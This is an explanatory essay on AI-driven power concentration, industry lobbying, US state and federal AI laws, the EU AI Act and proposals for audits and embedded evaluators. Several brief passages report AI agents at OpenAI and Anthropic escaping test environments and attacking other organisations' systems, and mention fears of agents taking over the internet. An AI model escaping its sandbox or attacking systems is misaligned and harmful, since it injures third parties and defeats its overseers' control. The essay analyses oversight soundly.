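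In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the idea to AI, arguing that when governments and companies can get their income from AI instead of from people's work, they will lose the incentive to invest in people. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff, then automate increasingly senior jobs. They propose spreading AI that makes individuals more capable, strengthening democratic institutions, and preventing AI catastrophes by technical means so that nobody can use the danger to justify centralised control.

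The comparison with oil could understate the danger, because oil money replaces only taxpayers. Saudi Arabia still needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, and AI might replace them too. The comparison could also overstate the danger, because many oil states were poor or autocratic when the money arrived, whereas the leading AI companies are in a rich country with old democratic institutions. The dispute over the 1970s suggests that it also matters who receives the profits. Private companies now collect most of the money from AI, as foreign oil companies once did with oil. As a result, a government may come to depend less on its taxpayers and more on a few companies, which would change whom it listens to without making it independent.

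### What the labour share shows

The labour share, the percentage of an economy's output or income that goes to workers as pay and benefits, is one sign of how much the economy needs people. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that the American share had been remarkably stable at around 60 per cent for more than a century. Official figures for American business show less stability. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports a record low in a series that began in 1947.

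A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6 per cent in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 was on course to be the first year below 50 per cent since 1929, when records began. This measure covers the whole economy but leaves out what self-employed people earn, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

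Most of the decline came before generative AI. The business measure stood at 63.9 per cent in early 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*) and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). So about 7 or more of the 11 percentage points lost since 2000 had gone long before ChatGPT's release in 2022.

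Economists have offered many explanations for the earlier fall, including weaker unions, competition from imports and business owners who take their pay as profit. Another is the growth of "superstar" companies, which sell a great deal with few employees. Suppose these companies pay workers 40 per cent of their output and other companies pay 65 per cent. If the superstars grow from a fifth of the economy to half of it, the overall labour share falls from 60 to 52.5 per cent, even though no company has automated anything or changed the share it pays workers.

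AI may have contributed to the latest drop in the labour share without replacing many workers. Crosby reports that corporate profits rose by 9 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Spending on chips and data centres brings large profits to companies that employ relatively few people, which could lower the labour share. If this has happened, part of the drop could reverse when the building boom ends.

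Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). He also saw signs that in some sectors AI was replacing workers, especially younger and less experienced ones. Barr thought much would depend on whether AI became a cheap commodity, as the internet did, or whether a few companies kept the gains.

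Rising wages would not refute the argument either. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise as AI takes over tasks, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable, and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. Workers could therefore be very well paid a few years before they become unnecessary, which makes the theory hard to test in time to act on it. Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision. These would track human influence better than the labour share does, but companies would have to disclose them.

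### Slow organisations, votes and public resistance

Some critics doubt that institutions will hand over their work so readily. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by the technology. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They see institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and they want more work on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, likens AI to electricity and the internet, which also transformed society, rather than to a separate species.

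Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents produced. If the gap lasts, governments and companies will still need people for much of their work. But Kapoor and colleagues tested only current models, and they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

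A slower pace gives people time to respond, but it does not change what companies and governments gain by replacing people, so gradual disempowerment could still happen over decades. Slower progress is therefore a stronger reply to the coup scenario, which depends on somebody gaining a large lead before others can react. It also helps against gradual disempowerment if institutions use the time to reform, as Kapoor and colleagues want.

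Another objection is that rights can outlast the needs that produced them. Mass armies may have helped ordinary men win the vote, but Britain and the United States later abolished conscription without taking the vote away. Retired people do little paid work, yet they are among the voters politicians are most afraid to offend. Property rights also protect owners who contribute nothing.

These examples are only partly reassuring, because the state still needed its citizens' work and taxes when conscription ended, and pensioners have allies in every worker who expects to grow old. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that people could keep the right to vote while their votes lose their effect. If politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, elections will perhaps change little except who asks the questions. On property, they cite an essay by Beren Millidge,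 who points out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite holding most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) more broadly criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for treating technology as the driving force and society as passive. These accounts describe feedback that makes matters worse but almost none that slows the process down. Yet people respond to what they believe is coming. A rumour that a bank will fail can bring it down by making depositors withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could set off strikes, political movements or bans long before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls a rupture caused by such reactions a social singularity, and argues that the most serious disruptions may come from these reactions as well as from AI itself.

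Recent politics supports part of this argument. According to Reuters, the American midterm elections of November 2026 swung partly on a backlash against the rapid AI build-out. People objected while their jobs and votes still gave them influence.

Jedlička is less fair in suggesting that Kulveit and colleagues overlook resistance. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape opinion and policy. They also list countermeasures and think intervention is still possible. They disagree with Jedlička about whether opposition can win against competitors who gain by ignoring it. Opposition has sometimes won and sometimes lost in the past, and Jedlička does not estimate how often it succeeds. Conflict could also end badly for the public, since unrest gives a government another reason to want police that never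 refuse orders.

### Possible protections

Training AI models to refuse unlawful orders would address the coup scenario most directly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to agree on rules against helping with coups, and outsiders to check models for hidden loyalties. But it is hard to decide which orders are unlawful. People who seize power usually claim a legal basis, and a government that controls the legislature can change the law first. A model that refuses too readily might also leave an army unable to act in a real emergency. This training does little against insiders who can retrain the model, so the company also needs internal security and supervision. Refusing unlawful orders would not affect gradual disempowerment, because replacing clerks with AI is legal.

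Limits on how states and companies use AI would go further. Kulveit and colleagues mention requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting AI systems' ownership of assets. A state could also keep human soldiers and officials in posts where their refusal matters, even if machines would be cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues regard such rules mostly as stopgaps. The more money or military strength a limit takes away, the greater the temptation to evade it, and a country that keeps the limit may fall behind one that does not. A person who approves hundreds of AI decisions an hour also technically complies with an oversight rule but provides little real check.

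Shared access is meant to prevent any single group from getting far ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. In the same speech, Barr said competition has kept access fairly broad so far, according to IANS's *US: Fed's Barr warns AI could widen wealth gap* (2026). But wide access also gives strong models to people who would misuse them, and in several of the race models, more competitors meant more danger. One compromise is to share strong models among bodies that watch one another, such as legislatures, courts and the main political parties, but not with everyone. This would not protect workers' jobs, but it would make it harder for a president or a chief executive to outwit everyone else.

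Wider ownership would give people an income that does not depend on work, for example through a public fund that holds shares in AI companies. Alaska has done something similar on a modest scale since 1982, paying residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend required the legislature's approval each year. Voters then elected a governor who promised to restore full payments, but the legislature has usually paid less than the old formula would. Alaskans can at least vote on the matter. Kulveit and colleagues warn about remedies that make people depend on the state, and an income paid at the government's discretion would do that. Shares that people own personally would be harder to take away, though many owners might sell them early,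 and shareholders with small stakes rarely control a company.

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) identify data as something AI companies still need from people, including the journalists, researchers and artists whose work is used to train models. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and each producer alone has little power to demand more. Vincent and colleagues propose that producers form organisations to negotiate payment and how companies may use their work, much as a trade union negotiates wages. They think ordinary regulation would be too slow and too exposed to lobbying, and that openly available models would not be enough as long as the best models stay ahead of them or need a lot of capital to run profitably.

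Such organisations would face their own collective action problem, because a company can buy from whoever refuses to join, or take what is already online. They could also break competition law by agreeing on prices, so Vincent and colleagues want authorities to create "safe harbor" rules that permit this kind of bargaining. The largest AI companies might easily afford licences that would ruin their smaller rivals, which would concentrate power further. Producers would also lose leverage if models learned more from data that other models generate, or from tasks whose results a computer can check. Bargaining over data is therefore most promising while companies still need a steady supply of new human work, and producers would have to secure any lasting rights through agreements made in that period.

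## How AI companies influence the rules that bind them

If a government comes to depend less on its taxpayers and more on a few AI companies, those companies gain influence over its laws, including its laws on AI. The fight over American state AI laws offers some of the best evidence of how much influence they already have, because the bills are public and campaign groups must disclose much of their spending. AI companies and their investors won several early fights but lost ground in 2026.

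### Why so few companies build frontier models

Training a frontier model is a fixed cost, which a company pays before the model has any customers. If training costs $2 billion, a company with 100 million paying customers has to recover $20 from each, while one with 5 million has to recover $400 for a product that is no better. Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027.

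A newcomer also needs advanced chips, most of which Nvidia designs and sells to customers that order far ahead. And it needs investors who will tolerate enormous losses. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, more than 14 times the figure a year earlier, and a net loss of $80.7 billion (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). A net loss can include accounting charges as well as money spent, so Anthropic may have spent less than that figure suggests. Investors still valued the company at $1.3 trillion in November (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

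The market is concentrated but not a monopoly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI compete hard with one another, and Chinese developers publish strong models that anyone can download.

### Money, knowledge and the threat to leave

Companies this large can pay for lobbyists and election campaigns, and they also have information that officials need. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs. He says this is one reason Anthropic first supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results, and only later supported binding limits. Disclosure gives officials more information, but the companies still run most of the tests and write the reports.

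AI companies also gain influence by threatening to take investment elsewhere. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days. In 2024 OpenAI warned that a California safety bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Companies risk little by making such warnings, and a governor cannot easily tell which are bluffs.

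At the national level, the equivalent warning is that regulation will hand the lead to China. The companies helped make this race a reason to leave them alone, but the argument no longer depends on them. In September 2026, the leaders of the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. President Trump replied that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*).

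### State laws in California and New York

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced the safety bill SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several prominent academics and eight of California's Democrats in Congress. Anthropic asked Wiener to limit the state's power to act before harm had occurred and to drop a planned new regulator. Wiener accepted much of this, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

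A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill that Wiener also wrote. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its original text would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing the Act in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought it close to California's law.

| Bill | Main requirements | Outcome |
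|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | For models that cost more than $100 million to train: a safety plan, a means of shutting the model down, yearly outside audits, and no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
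| RAISE Act, New York | A similar published plan, incident reports within 72 hours, and a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The main duties in both laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026, which Amodei also describes as transparency legislation.

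The states dropped the duty to hold back a dangerous model, which was the duty that would have put a company at the greatest disadvantage in a race. This is what one would expect if industry pressure had worked, but there is also an innocent explanation. Amodei argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew how best to test for the dangers, so detailed rules might have forced companies to do useless paperwork and missed the real risks. The two explanations are hard to tell apart, because a lobbyist who wants a weaker bill will also say that the science is immature.

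California's later actions are evidence against the idea that the industry had captured the state. In November 2026, a report commissioned by Newsom recommended giving the state the power to "cap" recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns, and placing independent monitors inside AI companies. These recommendations go well beyond the bill he had vetoed. Xavier Becerra, who will succeed him, promised to work with the legislature on them starting in January.

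### Federal attempts to override the states

A company that dislikes 50 sets of rules can ask Congress for pre-emption, which means that federal law overrides state law. Uniform rules have advantages, since one model serves the whole country, but people disagree about what should replace the state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that banned enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years and put almost nothing in their place. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

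The White House then tried to act without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which a federal scheme would override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected each time that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state laws without authority from Congress.

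Pressure can lead a state to change a law even when those applying it have no legal authority to force the change. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law that mainly requires giving people notice. Butler's group said the new version had lost important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, because Governor Jared Polis had asked for changes to the original Act on the day he signed it.

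In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a compromise in Congress. Their draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also criticized it for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

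The two lawmakers' next version, the FRONTIER Act, was narrower. It would have stopped states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the most important state laws on frontier AI, mainly cover transparency and incident reporting, and neither requires outside audits. Even narrow pre-emption could therefore have stopped states from strengthening these laws or adding an audit requirement.

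On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a revision with "floor preemption", under which federal rules would set a minimum and any state law that protects people better would stand. This leaves open who decides which law is better. Suppose federal law requires a yearly audit and incident reports within 72 hours, while a state requires reports within 24 hours but no audit. The state law is stricter on reporting but weaker on audits, and a company would have an interest in arguing that, taken as a whole, it doesn't protect people better and so shouldn't stand.

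As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrode the state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills before Congress, including Trahan's, and finds that none would pre-empt stronger state laws. All three would let the federal government block dangerous models. A year earlier, the White House had been trying to remove state rules without setting federal ones.

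### Campaign money and the midterms

Investors and executives tried to prevent this shift. In August 2025 they launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favored light regulation and a single set of national rules. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the network started with roughly $100 million, and its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, as well as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each.

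A rival network, Public First, campaigned for stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit, on condition that the money was not spent on elections. The condition keeps Anthropic's own money out of campaigns, but the donation may free up other donors' money for campaigning.

Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had built up a large fund to reward friendly candidates and punish hostile ones. A group like this can influence legislation without winning many races. If legislators believe that a bill could bring $10 million of hostile advertising into their district, some will never introduce it, even though the group has spent nothing against them.

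The test of this strategy was Alex Bores's run for Congress. Bores, a New York legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary in June 2026. Stan estimates that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, although Sledge's total for both networks is slightly lower than those figures combined, at $21.3 million. By Sledge's count, that was more than two-fifths of everything they spent on primaries. Bores lost the safety network's most expensive race, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

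*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that, as of October, Leading the Future had received no new donations in the previous quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million gift after a backlash from OpenAI staff, and another major donor, Ron Conway, regretted contributing. Some of the network's recent money had gone to a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Meanwhile, several newer safety groups were announcing millions of dollars in donations and spending.

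Leading the Future's spending is also hard to trace. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept found that the group had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Published totals may therefore not show everything the money paid for.

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that safety groups "won big". Leading the Future took part in only one competitive general election, the Senate race in South Carolina, where groups linked to it spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

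Campaign groups like to quote their win rates, but these mean little if the groups spend on candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Leading the Future had so few competitive races that its record provides little more evidence than a single case. The Democratic wave also improved the win rates of groups that had backed Democrats. Stan notes that most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported lost, which suggests that party mattered more than AI money.

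It is also unclear how many people based their vote on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But in an October poll that let people name any issue, fewer than 0.5 per cent named AI or data centres as the most important. Both results can be right, because an issue can matter to many people even if almost nobody ranks it first. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but some may have been worried about electricity bills rather than catastrophe.

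Even so, these events don't fit a simple account of regulatory capture, in which a rich industry gets the laws it wants. Rival AI companies or their leaders funded opposite sides, and OpenAI's employees restrained their president. After the spending, lawmakers were writing stricter bills than before, although the money was meant to deter them from doing so.

### Where influence attracts less attention

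The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business wins most often when the public is not watching. The public does watch elections, so industry's failure there is weak evidence about how well it does in licensing offices and technical committees.

Nvidia may have influenced the US rules on its chip exports. Lau and colleagues write that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November 2026 showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. They included 225,000 for Tencent and Alibaba, both now on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped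 by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

Members of both parties demanded tighter controls after the approvals became public during a scandal over reports that Chinese intelligence had targeted Huang. This fits Culpepper's account. The scandal also showed how close the company and the government had become. Huang resigned, but Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed its directors to do so.

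### The European Union's AI Act

The EU has gone further than any American state. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how their models work, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave.

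Industry and governments have tried to weaken these duties. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation for the most general models, partly out of concern for two European developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, but the duties survived. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act, citing competitiveness. That November the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, and the proposal would delay them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

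The proposal had a practical justification, since the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. It also did not change the dates for general-purpose models. The delay would therefore mostly benefit companies that sell or use AI for particular purposes, many of them European, rather than the American frontier companies with the largest lobbying budgets.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, the maximum fine would be nearly $1 billion. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped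 from test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. The Next Web reported that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Act does not apply to some of the most dangerous work.

In the United States, the FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed the same two companies over possible breaches of consumer protection law, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The same agency had helped the industry in July by proposing to treat some state AI laws as pre-empted. An investigation does not prove that a regulator is independent, because a government can use one to punish a company it dislikes, and Anthropic had already clashed with the administration earlier in the year.

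### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

Some critics think the rules themselves are the danger. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, above all to keep competitors out. Bruce Yandle, another economist, later observed that bans on Sunday alcohol sales drew support from Baptists, whose sincere disapproval of drinking made the bans respectable, and from bootleggers, who profited when the legal shops closed.

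In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". People who worry far more about AI than Sacks does have made a similar accusation. In November 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares and others signed a statement accusing Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". Another signatory, Dan Hendrycks, said that many safety organisations agreed in private but feared losing relationships or funding. Outsiders cannot check that claim, and Hendrycks has advised Anthropic's competitor xAI. But the concern is reasonable, because a company that is close to its critics' donors can weaken oversight without approaching a regulator.

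The economic argument is again that fixed costs weigh more on small companies. If complying with a law costs $20 million a year, that is about 0.06 per cent of revenue for a company earning at Anthropic's rate in early 2026 and 40 per cent for a start-up with revenue of $50 million. Exemptions can prevent this. California and New York exempt companies with revenue below $500 million from the main duties, and at that threshold the same cost would be 4 per cent of revenue. Exemptions work less well for rules that hold a developer responsible for what others do with its model, because those rules weigh most on companies that publish their models for anyone to alter.

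Anthropic's record can be read as concern for safety or as self-interest. It has supported controls on chip exports, which may slow dangerous development in China and certainly hamper Chinese competitors. It has supported laws that bind it, but has also helped soften SB 1047. Amodei's proposal for mandatory federal testing would cover only models above a threshold of computing power, so it would exempt most start-ups but not a new company trying to build a frontier model.

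### Telling the two kinds of capture apart

Incumbents can benefit from both weak rules and rules that protect them, but the signs of each should differ. If companies have captured a regulator to avoid restrictions, we would expect duties to shrink between the draft and the final law, deadlines to slip, and the regulator to rarely use its powers. The removal of the release bans in California and New York fits this pattern, but the bills now in Congress do not.

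If large companies are using safety rules to keep others out, we would expect them to oppose exemptions for small companies, and start-ups to stay just below the threshold where the rules apply or sell themselves to an incumbent. We would also expect prices and the leaders' market shares to rise after a law takes effect. These effects are hard to test for because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and AI companies sell the same models everywhere, so no state without the law offers a clean comparison. Lobbying records could provide an answer sooner if companies had to publish the amendments they ask for. A company that requests stricter duties for itself and lighter ones for newcomers is not behaving like the bootleggers in Bruce Yandle's theory, who support regulation because it restricts their competitors.

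Share prices are another way to test whether regulation protects large AI companies, since investors should welcome rules that protect the companies they own. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that technology shares fell sharply after the midterms. This is only slight evidence against the theory, because investors mainly feared limits on data centres, which would hurt large companies whatever happened to safety law. A better test would be to compare how incumbents' shares and their smaller competitors' valuations move on the day a licensing bill advances. One of the three bills in Congress, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Licensing is the classic way to keep competitors out, so there is more reason to suspect this bill of protecting incumbents than a disclosure law,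 even though it would also give the government more power over them.

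## The White House Accord and the proposals to slow AI development

AI company employees had been asking for a slowdown for months before Congress took up these bills. At the end of July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, which means slowing it without halting it, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

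OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face earlier that month. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called the attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive also called for a slowdown, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, behaving as badly as OpenAI's had, might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed placing outside evaluators in every frontier company, then setting common limits within democratic countries, then coordinating with authoritarian governments.

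Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed on social media (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). But two months later, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice.

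### What the companies signed

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control and audit:

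1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

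The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties or deadlines and does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI, so it did not slow the race in Gan's model. It mentions that laws might follow, but Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

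A board committee could still be useful. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety until after the second 737 MAX crash. But a door plug blew off a Boeing plane more than four years after the company created the committee, and committee members answer to shareholders. The accord does not require anyone to tell a regulator what the auditors find.

### Risk assessments, licensed tests and the power to block

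Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, outlining what a federal law should contain. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they would have to disclose serious incidents publicly. These rules would cover the months before release, when OpenAI's agents did their damage. But each company would write its own assessment. Anthropic has found its own thresholds hard to measure, so a company in a hurry could often choose a reassuring estimate that it could defend.

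Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would therefore test the models as well. But if companies can choose and pay their testers, the testers will depend on them for income, and strict testers will lose business.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). In Gujarat, India, factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. A licensing law could easily copy the payment and assignment rules. Checking the auditors' findings would be harder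 for AI than for smoke, because two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk. He wants a defined administrative process to guard against "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports this power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements, because no one knows much about how to measure the risks. A government might block a company it dislikes, or let a dangerous model through because it fears falling behind China. It might also lack the information it needs to see a reason to block, as the Federal Aviation Administration did when it certified the 737 MAX.

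### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who would work inside AI companies, are meant to supply that information. Amodei wants them to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished products and how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this in September without waiting for its rivals, and has since begun working with such evaluators.

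Earlier reviews give some idea of what access can reveal. METR, the non-profit evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders could not have calculated this from public information. But Anthropic had invited METR and, as its redactions showed, could decide what METR published.

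Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since some bank supervisors work alongside the bank's employees, but their record is mixed. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His confidential 2009 review found that they deferred too much to the banks and hesitated to contradict their own superiors. One employee told him that supervisors placed in banks began to take the bank's side within weeks. The supervisors had access, but working with bank employees every day made them less willing to use what they learned against them.

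In a later example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another federal bank regulator, had dozens of examiners at Wells Fargo while the bank's employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. In a 2017 review of its own conduct, the OCC found that its examiners had known in 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints linked to sales pressure and had not properly followed them up.

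Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had been slow to recognise how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and had not made it fix the problems they did find. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed. Its assets had roughly tripled in two years, and its supervisors were still using procedures that suited a smaller, slower-moving bank. The case is weaker evidence about embedding, because the bank had a dedicated supervisory team but not one permanently based there. It is a closer match for AI in its pace of change, because AI companies also change faster than their overseers are used to.

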